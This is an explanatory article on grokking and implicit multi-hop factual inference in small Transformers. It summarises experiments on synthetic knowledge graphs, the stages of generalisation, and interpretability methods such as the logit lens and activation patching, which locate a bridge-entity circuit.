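# Grokking and multi-hop factual inference in Transformers

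## Single facts, inferred facts and delayed generalisation

Multi-hop factual inference means answering a question by combining stored facts. For example, someone who knows that Barack Obama's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out the year Barack's wife was born. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, often learn both facts but still get the combined question wrong when they have to answer immediately. In 2024, researchers at Ohio State University and Carnegie Mellon found that a small Transformer can learn to combine facts this way, but only if training continues long after it has fitted all its training data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

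### Triples and the facts that follow from them

A knowledge graph is a set of statements of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Barack, wife, Michelle) and (Michelle, born in, 1964). Each of these triples is an atomic fact, meaning a single stored statement. Entities are the points of the graph, and each relation is a labelled arrow from one point to another.

The two triples share Michelle, who is the tail of one and the head of the other, so a fixed rule yields a further statement. For any entities h, b and t and any relations r₁ and r₂:

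(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together imply (h, r₁, r₂, t).

Filling in the names gives the inferred fact (Barack, wife, born in, 1964), or "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Barack is the head, 1964 is the tail, and Michelle is the bridge entity. A question about this fact mentions Barack and the two relations but not Michelle, so whoever answers has to identify her. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Boshi Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares atomic facts to the axioms of a formal system and inferred facts to its theorems.

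Chaining facts in this way is called composition, and each link is called a hop. Wang and colleagues also studied comparison, which involves looking up the same attribute of two entities and relating the values. For example, Barack was born in 1961 and Michelle in 1964, so Barack is older. Comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the result of the other.

### Facts in the weights

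A Transformer is a long series of numerical operations. Training adjusts the numbers in them, called weights, until the network gives a high probability to the right next token (a word or part of a word). The network has no table of facts to look up. A model holds a fact in its weights if, for example, it completes "Michelle was born in" with 1964 when nothing else in the prompt reveals the year.

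*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the prompt also states that the singer is Stevie Wonder and that his mother is Lula, the model only has to combine these two facts. If it doesn't, the model has to recall both from its weights.

A model can combine these facts in two ways. In a written chain of thought, it first writes that Barack's wife is Michelle, then gives her birth year. Every word it writes becomes part of its input, so the second lookup can start from Michelle's name. In implicit reasoning, the model reaches the answer in one forward pass, a single run from input to output, without writing any intermediate steps. In their survey *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify the number of layers as the main limit on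 how many steps fit into one pass. Written reasoning gets around this limit because the second lookup starts in a new pass.

Wang and colleagues point out that written steps are not available during large-scale pretraining, when a model acquires most of its abilities, so models cannot always rely on them. A model that cannot combine facts internally also has to store each conclusion separately, which wastes capacity and makes corrections harder. If a model has stored "Barack's wife was born in 1964" as a separate fact, editing Michelle's birth year leaves the old conclusion in place. Yang and colleagues raise this problem for attempts to edit models one fact at a time.

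### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic knowledge, and introduced the term "compositionality gap" for a model's failure to combine facts it knows. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single hops right. If a model knows both facts behind 100 questions and misses 40 of the combined ones, its gap is 40 per cent.

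Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that it did shrink, from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested (1 billion parameters) to 39 per cent in the largest (405 billion), though there was no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. These figures are averages over four tasks, only two of which concern facts about the world; the others are arithmetic and translating antonyms into Spanish. They also measured a gap of 18 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model, against 49 per cent for GPT-4o. But o4-mini had 2,000 tokens in which to reason before answering, so its score is not evidence about implicit reasoning.

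Newer models do better even without that help. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, required immediate answers and found that GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. Subramani later found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, though still bad at some of them. Large models can therefore sometimes combine facts in one pass, but it is unclear why their ability to do so lags so far behind their knowledge of the facts.

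Part of the gap between single-hop and multi-hop accuracy may come from how researchers measure it. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that a model that answers a single-hop question correctly once may still fail to reproduce the fact inside a chain. Unreliable recall would then look like a failure to combine facts. But this probably doesn't explain every case, because in the experiments of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), fine-tuned models reached near-perfect accuracy on single facts while their two-hop and three-hop answers stayed at chance.

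### Grokking

Research on grokking began with arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to zero after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network was trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

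Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 update steps. The network showed very little sign of learning on the held-out half until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy there. Anyone who had stopped training at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Another table covered the composition of permutations of five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of that table, removing 1 per cent of the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

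Weight decay was the most helpful adjustment that Power and colleagues tried. It shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, in addition to the change computed from the data. With their usual settings, a weight lost a thousandth of its size per step, so it stayed large only if the training examples kept increasing it. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Grokking can also happen without it, as it did in the famous division run.

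Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in tasks on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the kind of algorithmic tasks where it was first observed. The delay therefore depends on how a model is trained as well as on the task. Wang and colleagues saw the same late rise in accuracy on two-hop questions over knowledge graphs.

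### Layers, positions and hidden states

The two-hop question about where Barack's wife was born enters the network as three tokens, "Barack", "wife" and "born in", at positions h, r₁ and r₂. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. The model that Wang and colleagues used has eight layers, and each list has 768 numbers. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. A forward pass therefore fills in a grid of hidden states, with layers running upwards and token positions running from left to right.

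Within each layer of this grid, a mechanism called attention copies information only from earlier positions to later ones. Between layers, information only moves up. The network reads its answer off the top layer at the last position, r₂. The state at r₁ can draw on "Barack" and "wife" but not on "born in", which makes it a natural place for Michelle to appear. Each layer in a standard Transformer has its own weights, so layer 6 cannot look up a fact stored in layer 2.

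### A graph of eight facts

Experimenters need to know whether a network has learnt the rule of composition or merely the conclusions it saw. They therefore control which atomic facts take part in inferred facts during training. Here is a small graph, with such a division imposed on it:

| | Atomic fact | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Barack, wife, Michelle) | ID |
| 2 | (Sasha, mother, Michelle) | ID |
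| 3 | (Michelle, born in, 1964) | ID |
| 4 | (Michelle, birthplace, Chicago) | ID |
| 5 | (Chicago, state, Illinois) | ID |
| 6 | (Malia, mother, Michelle) | OOD |
| 7 | (Michelle, brother, Craig) | OOD |
| 8 | (Craig, born in, 1962) | OOD |

The network trains on all eight facts. Facts 1 to 5 are in-distribution (ID), meaning they also appear inside inferred facts during training. Facts 6 to 8 are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they appear in training only on their own. Despite the label, the network has learnt the OOD facts as thoroughly as the others.

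Eleven two-hop questions follow from the graph. Four go into training, and the other seven fall into four test splits, named for the group of the first hop and then of the second:

| Set | Hops | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | ID, ID | Barack's wife's birthplace (Chicago); Sasha's mother's birth year (1964); Sasha's mother's birthplace (Chicago); the state of Michelle's birthplace (Illinois) |
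| Test-II | ID, ID | Barack's wife's birth year (1964) |
| Test-OI | OOD, ID | Malia's mother's birth year (1964); Malia's mother's birthplace (Chicago) |
| Test-IO | ID, OOD | Barack's wife's brother (Craig); Sasha's mother's brother (Craig) |
| Test-OO | OOD, OOD | Malia's mother's brother (Craig); Michelle's brother's birth year (1962) |

The Test-II question combines two parts, "Barack's wife" and Michelle's birth year, that the network was trained on in other chains but never together. A network that only memorises conclusions will answer it incorrectly. Wang and colleagues tested the II and OO cases. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added the two mixed splits, which make it possible to tell which hop fails.

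The ratio φ is the number of inferred facts in training divided by the number of atomic facts they are built from. In the small graph that is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. The experiments use far higher values. Ye and colleagues generated 2,000 entities with 20 atomic facts each and assigned 95 per cent of these 40,000 facts, or 38,000, to the ID group. Their training set had 273,600 inferred facts built from those 38,000, so φ was 7.2. Most of the possible chains were still unseen, because each ID fact leads to an entity with about 19 ID facts of its own, which gives about 722,000 ID–ID chains. There are far fewer chains of two OOD facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph built the same way and has 1,987 questions for Test-OO, compared with 3,000 for each of the other splits.

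### What makes these tasks toys

In the usual experiment, each arrow in the graph points to an entity drawn at random, with all entities equally likely. In real data, a few entities have hundreds of recorded facts and many have two or three. Real facts are also correlated, so someone who has never heard of a French president's wife can guess that she was born in France. Such guessing is useless in a random graph, which makes the test cleaner but less realistic. The graph also has exactly one tail for each pair of head and relation, whereas a real person may have several brothers.

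Names are also simpler, since each entity is normally a single token, while a real name usually spans several tokens and shares some of them with other names. Wang and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving every entity a first and last name. The more entities shared a name, the later the model generalised to unseen ID questions, but it eventually did so in every case.

An advantage of training on a synthetic graph is that researchers know exactly what the training data contains. With a commercial language model, nobody outside the developer can say which facts appeared together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" simply because the actress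 and the country often appear in the same texts. Experimenters can rule out this shortcut when they use a synthetic graph.

Ye and colleagues argue that the mixture of facts is realistic because chains are probably more common than isolated facts in the text that language models learn from, and most entities appear in richly connected contexts. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than measure it in a corpus. Venuto and Venuto (2026) are more cautious in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, where they warn that their use of synthetic data limits how directly the findings apply to natural language.

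This raises several questions. What changes inside a network between memorising its training data and first completing "Barack's wife was born in" correctly, and how large must φ be for that change to happen? Why does chaining fail on facts the network has seen only in isolation, when comparison does not, and can a different design or different training examples fix it? Do any of these results hold outside the toy setting, in real knowledge graphs, ordinary prose, and language models trained on data that wasn't arranged for this purpose?

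## How a Transformer moves from memorising to inferring

To observe the change from memorising to inferring, Wang and colleagues trained a network from random starting weights on a synthetic graph. The graph had 2,000 entities and 40,000 atomic facts, split 95:5 between ID and OOD. Ye and colleagues later copied these sizes and this split. Each entity had 20 relations, chosen at random from a set of 200.

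In the run described here, φ was 7.2, so an ID fact such as (Barack, wife, Michelle) was the first hop of about seven training questions on average. The Test-II questions came from the roughly twelve other questions that the graph allowed for each fact.

The network had the same design as GPT-2, with eight layers and 12 attention heads (attention mechanisms that run side by side) in each layer. Wang and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a standard algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately, and set its weight decay to 0.1. The learning rate, which controls the overall size of the updates, was 10⁻⁴ after a 2,000-step warm-up. Each step used 512 examples, so one pass through the 313,600 training facts took a little over 600 steps.

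### The training curve

After about 14,000 steps, or 23 passes through the data, the network got over 99 per cent of its training facts right, both atomic and inferred. Until then, its accuracy on Test-II questions had never exceeded 9.2 per cent, which is poor but better than guessing. About 200 facts use each relation, so guessing among the tails that match the second relation would be right about 0.5 per cent of the time. The network had therefore learnt something that helped with unseen questions before it finished memorising.

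Accuracy on Test-II then kept rising, although training accuracy was already close to its maximum. Test-II accuracy became nearly perfect after roughly 700,000 steps (more than 1,100 passes through the same facts), about 50 times as many as the network had needed to fit the training data.

Weight decay may explain why this takes so long. With these settings, it removes one part in 100,000 of each weight at every step. This assumes that the learning rate stays constant after the warm-up, as it does by default in EleutherAI's *Transformer Reasoning*, a modified copy of the original code. A weight that the training data did nothing to maintain would lose only 13 per cent of its size in 14,000 steps, but 99.9 per cent in 700,000. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, which fits this calculation but doesn't prove that weight decay alone determines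 how long generalisation takes.

Accuracy on Test-OO questions stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps, or about 3,300 passes through the training data, although the network had learnt every individual OOD fact. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to where the network stores its facts.

Later experiments had the same result. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer Transformer on a graph of the same size, and its accuracy on Test-OO never rose above zero. One of them was also on Wang's team, and they work at the same university as most of that team, so this is not a fully independent check. Venuto and Venuto, who have no such connection, also found accuracy near zero on a graph a tenth of the size, with weight decay of 0.03 instead of 0.1.

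### A third stage

Ye and colleagues, who added the mixed splits, kept the same ratio and network design but doubled the number of examples per step. They found three stages:

1. The network memorises the atomic facts and the training questions, and gets very few unseen questions right.
2. Accuracy rises on Test-II, as in the earlier experiment.
3. Accuracy rises on Test-OI, more slowly and after much more training.

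In the Obama example, the network in the third stage can give Malia's mother's birth year, although (Malia, mother, Michelle) never appeared in a chain during training. It still can't name Barack's wife's brother, because (Michelle, brother, Craig) is an OOD fact in the second position. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO never rose. The failure Wang and colleagues reported is therefore narrower than it first appeared, because the network can use a fact that appeared only in isolation as the first step of a chain, though not as the second.

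The third stage also depends on what share of the atomic facts are ID. Ye and colleagues varied this share while holding the total number of atomic facts and the ratio φ constant. The network reached the third stage with 80 per cent ID facts, but only the second with 50 or 30 per cent. According to their explanation, the hidden states produced by OOD facts gradually come to resemble those produced by ID facts about the same entity only when ID facts dominate. A network trained on data where isolated facts are common may therefore fail on Test-OI.

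### Learning to infer without atomic facts

Ye and colleagues tested whether a network must learn single facts before it can combine them by removing all the atomic facts and training only on two-hop questions. The network still learnt to answer Test-II questions.

The small graph shows how this could be possible. Suppose a network has learnt that Barack's wife and Sasha's mother were both born in Chicago, and that Sasha's mother was born in 1964. If it treats "Barack's wife" and "Sasha's mother" as the same person, it can work out that Barack's wife was born in 1964 without learning that her name is Michelle. One shared birthplace would be weak evidence for this match, since many people were born in Chicago. But in the experiment, each such pair of head and relation appeared in about seven questions, which gave the network more evidence.

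Adding the ID atomic facts made generalisation start significantly earlier. Neither run in this comparison included OOD facts, so the difference came from the ID facts. Ye and colleagues attribute this to one-way attention, which makes the hidden states at "wife" identical for the inputs "Barack, wife" and "Barack, wife, born in". Training on the single fact pushes the state at "wife" towards representing Michelle, and the model then starts from that same state when it answers the two-hop question.

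To check this, they removed some of the ID atomic facts but kept the two-hop questions built from them. The network still learnt to state the missing facts, at about the same time as it learnt to answer Test-II questions. In effect, it inferred facts such as who Barack's wife was from the two-hop questions about her.

This only worked when most of the ID atomic facts remained. When Ye and colleagues removed all of them and kept the OOD facts, the network at first recovered some of the missing facts but later lost that ability, while its accuracy on Test-II kept rising. It seems to have learned internal representations of the bridge entities that it could use in a chain but could not turn into names. Accuracy on Test-OI stayed near chance. So a network doesn't need atomic facts to do well on Test-II, but it needs the ID ones to reach the third stage.

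### Replication and cost

Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, repeated the experiment with the same graph size and φ = 7.2. Accuracy again rose first on the training questions, then on Test-II, and then on Test-OI, where it passed 80 per cent. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO stayed near zero for all 3.5 million steps.

Step counts from different experiments can't be compared directly because the number of examples per step varies. Zhang and colleagues used four processors with 1,024 examples on each. If every step combined all four, their network was trained on about 14 billion examples, counting repeats, or 14 times as many as in the 2-million-step run. This makes it much less likely that slightly longer training would eliminate the second-hop failure.

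| Experiment | Examples per step | Hardware | Longest training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 512 | Nvidia A6000 and A100 | 96 hours |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,024 | Nvidia RTX 3090 | 3 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,024 on each of 4 processors | Huawei Ascend 910B | 263 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe their network as still memorising at 3,000 steps and as generalising to Test-II by 100,000. If training ran at an even pace, it reached 100,000 steps in under eight of its 263 hours. Over the remaining ten and a half days, performance rose slowly on Test-OI but not on the other two splits.

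### Names made of two tokens

In their check with first and last names, Wang and colleagues varied how many entities shared each name. With 50 first names and 50 last names for 2,000 entities, for example, 40 entities shared each name. Sharing names delayed improvement on Test-II, but the network still fitted the training data quickly. Accuracy on Test-OO remained at zero.

They suggest two reasons for the delay. A network with 100 name tokens instead of 2,000 has fewer weights to store information in, because each token has its own weights. The network also has more to work out in the middle of a question. If the bridge entity is Michelle Obama, it needs to represent "Obama" as well as "Michelle", since many other entities are also called Michelle. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the bridge entity's last name from the hidden state at the first relation. The classifier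 became more accurate as the network trained, and was perfect by the end.

This check used φ = 12.6, where networks generalise faster than at 7.2, so it does not show how much shared names would matter at a lower ratio.

### How sudden is the shift?

Grokking on two-hop questions is more gradual than the sudden insight that descriptions of it often suggest. Accuracy starts as high as 9.2 per cent and takes hundreds of thousands of steps to approach 100. The changes inside the network are also gradual.

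Wang and colleagues measured these changes by activation patching in a run with φ = 9. They took 300 training questions, replaced one hidden state at a time with the state from a slightly altered question, and measured the share of questions for which the network's answer changed, which they call the state's causal strength. The network answered all 300 questions correctly throughout, so any change in causal strength reflected a change in how it reached its answers. At the start of grokking, the middle-layer state at the first relation, where Michelle would be represented, had very little influence on the answer. Its influence then grew substantially, and they describe the changes in causal strength as "monotone and smooth".

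Two other measurements point to a gradual process. Ye and colleagues compared the hidden states that different questions produce for the same bridge entity, such as "Barack's wife" and "Sasha's mother" for Michelle. These states became steadily more alike as Test-II accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues swapped such states between questions and checked whether the network still answered correctly. Early in training it usually didn't. Swaps of states from ID facts began to work as Test-II accuracy rose, and swaps of states from OOD facts began to work later, as Test-OI accuracy rose.

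Research on arithmetic had already reached a similar conclusion. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer Transformers to add numbers modulo 113. They worked out that a fully trained network treats addition as rotation around a circle, then measured how far it had developed this method at earlier points in training. They found that the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the general method, and in a third phase lost the memorised answers through weight decay. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, when the general method was already in place.

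A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives this account of grokking, and notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures are therefore better at showing afterwards that progress was gradual than at predicting when a network will generalise on a new task. It is uncertain whether the last phase happens in the same way with two-hop questions, because Wang and colleagues tracked the growth of the new pathway but did not separately measure when the memorised answers disappeared.

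In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that during grokking, the network slowly brings more facts into a pathway it established early for others, rather than suddenly acquiring a new way of reasoning. Their evidence comes from questions with OOD facts in networks whose layers share weights. These networks fitted their training data at about 100,000 steps and took another 200,000 to start identifying the bridge entity consistently. Their final answers became stable only after a million steps. An ordinary Transformer might behave differently, but these networks, too, could identify Michelle well before they could reliably use her to find the answer.

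An accuracy curve can hide this kind of progress because a near miss counts as wrong. If the network's score for the correct answer, 1964, rises steadily but stays just below its score for 1961, accuracy doesn't change until a small further rise puts 1964 first. The curve also averages over thousands of facts that the network learns to use at different times. At a checkpoint early in the second stage, Ye and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on questions whose second-hop fact had appeared more often in that position during training. A single question could therefore go from wrong to right abruptly while the average rose slowly, but none of these groups published curves for individual questions.

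## The circuit that forms for two-step inference

A network may correctly complete "Barack's wife was born in" with 1964 whether or not it first identifies Michelle. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers examine the hidden states. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see which token a state most resembles, and activation patching to test whether the answer depends on that state.

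### Reading a hidden state

A Transformer stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies that list entry by entry with the top-layer state at the last position and adds up the products. The token with the highest score, or logit, becomes the answer.

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, makes the same comparison with a state from a lower layer. If h is the hidden state, N is the rescaling that the network applies before its final step, and E is a table with one row of numbers per token, then

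scores = E × N(h).

If Michelle gets the highest score at layer 5 in the "wife" position, the state there is interpreted as Michelle. Wang and colleagues summarised the results across many questions using the mean reciprocal rank of the expected token. Each question scores 1 if the token ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and the scores are averaged over all questions.

The lens can miss information, because the middle layers need not use the same format as the top layer. It can also find information that the network never uses. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar warning about linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from hidden states. A successful probe shows where information is present but doesn't prove that it affects the answer.

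### Testing what a state does

Activation patching tests for an effect by changing one state and leaving the rest of the input alone. It takes three runs:

1. In the normal run, the network processes "Barack, wife, born in" and answers 1964. The experimenters record every hidden state.
2. In the perturbed run, they change the token below the state they want to test. For a state above "wife", they might replace "wife" with "mother", which changes the answer to 1942. They record the states again.
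3. In the intervention, they run the original question once more but overwrite the chosen state with its counterpart from the perturbed run. The network then recomputes everything that depends on that state.

If the answer is no longer 1964, the original answer depended on the state. A state's causal strength is the share of questions whose answers change, so a state that changes the answer to 240 of Wang and colleagues' 300 questions has a causal strength of 0.8. They measured it for all 21 states in layers 1 to 7, one for each position in each layer. Some earlier studies added random noise to the input instead of replacing a token, but noise can produce inputs unlike anything the network has processed.

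Causal strength counts any change of answer, not only a change to 1942. A high value therefore shows that the state affects the answer, but not that it represents Michelle. Wang and colleagues relied on the logit lens to argue that it does.

### One question, layer by layer

After grokking, the states that matter for the question about Barack's wife are these:

| Layer | At "Barack" | At "wife" | At "born in" |
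|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (output) | | | 1964 |
| 5 | | Michelle | born in |
| 0 (input) | Barack | wife | born in |

In layers 1 to 5, the network combines "Barack" with "wife" and retrieves the fact that his wife is Michelle. By layer 5, the state at "wife" (the bridge state) decodes to Michelle, while the state at "born in" still decodes to "born in". The network can't look up a birth year before it has identified the person, so it carries the second relation to later layers until Michelle is available.

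In layers 6 to 8, attention copies information from the bridge state to the last position. At that position, the network combines Michelle with "born in", retrieves her birth year and outputs 1964. The upper layers need their own copy of this second fact, which is why chaining fails for some facts. Comparison avoids this failure because both of its lookups happen in the lower layers.

Wang and colleagues found this circuit by elimination, starting with the nine states in layers 0, 5 and 8. They removed the layer-8 states at "Barack" and "wife" because these have no path to the answer, and the layer-5 state at "Barack" because replacing it had little effect after grokking. Changing "Barack" or "wife" did not affect the layer-5 state at "born in", so information about the person must reach the last position above layer 5.

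Zhang and colleagues tested this last step in a network they had trained. They blocked attention from the second relation to the first in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it in the lower layers barely changed accuracy on two-hop questions, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Their logit-lens readings changed at the same depth. Above layer 5, the probability of the second relation fell at the last position and the probability of the answer rose.

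This coarse description of the network identifies the states that carry the information and the layers that combine them, but not the individual attention heads that move the representation of Michelle to the last position or the weights that store her birth year.

### What changes during grokking

Wang and colleagues tracked these states from when the network had fitted its training data. The bridge state already read as Michelle at that point, though its causal strength was still very low, and it still read as Michelle throughout grokking.

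As that strength grew, "born in" also rose in the logit-lens ranking for the layer-5 state at the last position. The upper layers were learning to combine Michelle with "born in". Wang and colleagues conclude that the network gradually formed the second hop during grokking and had previously answered mostly by associating the whole sequence "Barack, wife, born in" directly with 1964. They attribute the eventual switch to the generalising circuit having fewer facts to store.

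The network represents Michelle before it uses that representation to answer two-hop questions because of causal masking (one-way attention). At "wife", the states from layer 1 upwards depend only on "Barack" and "wife", so they are the same in the two-hop question as in the single fact. The early logit-lens reading may therefore show only that the network has learnt who Barack's wife is.

Zhang and colleagues could read the bridge entity throughout training except at 3,000 steps, when their network was still memorising. At that point the answer already had a significant probability, but the bridge entity was not yet clearly formed. Wang and colleagues may not have seen this only because they started measuring once memorisation was complete. They also plotted the bridge entity's rank, whereas Zhang and colleagues plotted its probability, and a token can rank first while its probability is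 still low.

### Moving a bridge between questions

Ordinary patching shows that an answer depends on a state, but not what the state represents. So Ye and colleagues devised cross-query semantic patching, in which they predict the exact answer a transplanted state should produce.

Suppose the source question is "Barack, wife, birthplace", with the answer Chicago, and the target question is "Hillary, husband, born in", with the answer 1946. The experimenters copy the state at "wife" from the source and insert it at "husband" in the target, at the same layer. If the state represents Michelle in a form that the rest of the network can use, the output should be her birth year, 1964, which is not the original answer to either question. An output of 1946 would mean that the inserted state had no effect, and any other wrong answer would mean that it disrupted the network without providing a usable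 representation of Michelle.

Let r(e) be the entity that relation r leads to from entity e. If the source begins with e₁ and r₁, and the target ends with r₇, the patch succeeds only if the network outputs r₇(r₁(e₁)). The source's last token makes no difference, because causal masking keeps it from affecting the copied state.

Ye and colleagues tried this at each layer and position for many pairs of questions. It worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and they chose layer 5 for further analysis. While the network was still memorising, the success rate was close to zero at every layer and position.

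That early failure is also evidence that the network did not produce 1964 from a stored answer linked to the pair "Barack, wife". It could have stored such an answer if "Barack's wife was born in" was itself a training question. If stored answers worked that way, some patches should have succeeded during memorisation, when the network could already answer its training questions, but they began to work only once it could generalise.

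### Readable bridges and usable bridges

Ye and colleagues next compared these results with how often they could read the bridge entity from the same layer-5 state. In immediate probing, they applied the logit lens directly to the state. In full-run probing, they inserted the state at the same position in a randomly chosen question, let the remaining layers process it, and read the result.

They separated bridges by the fact that led to them. In the Obama example, Michelle is an ID-derived bridge when the question starts with "Barack, wife" and an OOD-derived bridge when it starts with "Malia, mother". The table gives the percentage of bridges they could read in each of the three stages of training:

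| Bridge and method | Memorising | Generalising to Test-II | Generalising to Test-OI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-derived, immediate | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| ID-derived, full-run | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| OOD-derived, immediate | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| OOD-derived, full-run | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

At the stage shown in the first row, the lens could already read 92.1 per cent of ID-derived bridges, even though the network could answer almost no unseen two-hop questions and transplanted states almost never worked. The network therefore does not necessarily use a bridge that the lens can read.

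Ye and colleagues also report no significant difference between ID-derived and OOD-derived bridges in the second stage. That holds for full-run probing (99.9 and 98.6 per cent), but immediate probing gives 98.8 per cent for ID-derived bridges and 81.3 per cent for OOD-derived ones. If a readable bridge were enough, even 81.3 per cent should have let the network answer many Test-OI questions correctly, but it failed on them.

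The reverse can happen too, as in Ye and colleagues' run without ID atomic facts, where the network apparently used bridge entities that it could not map to their output tokens. A negative logit lens result is therefore hard to interpret, because a bridge entity might be present in a form that the lens cannot decode.

### Why the states have to agree

A state decodes to Michelle as long as her token scores higher than every other token. The states for "Barack, wife" and "Sasha, mother" can both meet this condition and still be very different vectors. If they are, upper layers that have learnt to find a birth year from one may not be able to find it from the other.

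Ye and colleagues measured how similar such states were using cosine similarity. Treat each state as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. For two arrows u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For each bridge entity, they averaged all the ID-derived states to get a centre, c, and calculated two scores:

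- **ID cohesion** is the average of cos(h, c) over the entity's ID-derived states h.
- **OOD alignment** is the average of cos(h, c) over its OOD-derived states h, with the same centre c.

They then averaged each score over all entities. For Michelle, cohesion would measure how closely the states for "Barack, wife" and "Sasha, mother" agree, and alignment would measure how close "Malia, mother" comes to them. On average, 20 facts in the experiment lead to each entity, and only about one is OOD, so the alignment score for a single entity is based on very few states. The average over all entities is more reliable.

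During memorisation, states for the same entity were scattered. Cohesion then rose with Test-II accuracy, and alignment rose later with Test-OI accuracy. In runs where ID facts made up only 50 or 30 per cent of the total, alignment stayed low and Test-OI accuracy never rose.

Ye and colleagues argue that this clustering is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. The network has to represent Michelle consistently, and it also has to learn to use that representation in the next hop. The eight-layer network seems to learn both at about the same time, so cohesion and Test-II accuracy rise together. But when Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, and when they trained a network on three-hop questions, cohesion levelled off early while accuracy on unseen ID questions was still rising. By then the states were consistent, but the network had not finished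 learning the later hops.

Test-OI is a cleaner comparison because its second hops use ID facts that the network can already handle. The network only has to align the OOD-derived states with the others. As this explanation predicts, alignment and Test-OI accuracy stayed closely linked even in the larger model, where both fluctuated considerably during training.

The evidence that clustering is not sufficient is stronger than the evidence that it is necessary. Cohesion without full accuracy is a direct counterexample to sufficiency. The evidence for necessity is mainly that cohesion and accuracy rise together, and some other change in the network could in principle cause both increases.

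### Replacing Michelle with Michelle

Zhang and colleagues used entity patching to test whether the states agree. They replaced one state with another that should represent the same entity, so the answer should not change. Ye and colleagues had instead inserted a different bridge entity and checked for a new answer. For "Barack, wife, born in", entity patching would replace the layer-5 state at "wife" with the state that "Sasha, mother" produces. If both states represent Michelle in the same way, the network should still answer 1964.

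An unchanged answer could also mean that the network does not use the state. To check this, they replaced the state with random noise, and accuracy fell. The state at "born in" might also have already contained the answer, especially early in training, so they replaced it too, with one from a question with a different answer. The network could then get 1964 only by using the inserted Michelle.

Patches from ID facts began to succeed first, as accuracy on Test-II rose, and patches from OOD facts followed, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. Cohesion and alignment rose in the same order. The patches are better evidence than the scores alone because they show that the upper layers can use one state in place of the other.

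The states appear to contain more than the entity's name. Zhang and colleagues averaged the states for each entity and compared every pair. Entities with more neighbours in common tended to have more similar states, whether the shared neighbours were heads of facts leading to them or tails of facts about them. Sharing incoming relations had a similar effect, but sharing outgoing relations made almost no difference. Very few pairs overlap much because the graph is random, so this pattern depends on a small number of entities.

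### Bridges in English questions

The bridge appears at the first relation partly because of word order. In "Barack, wife, born in", the person comes first, so the network can identify Michelle as soon as it reaches "wife". English also allows the opposite order, as in "the birth year of the wife of Barack". There, causal masking prevents the state at "wife" from representing Michelle, because "Barack" comes later.

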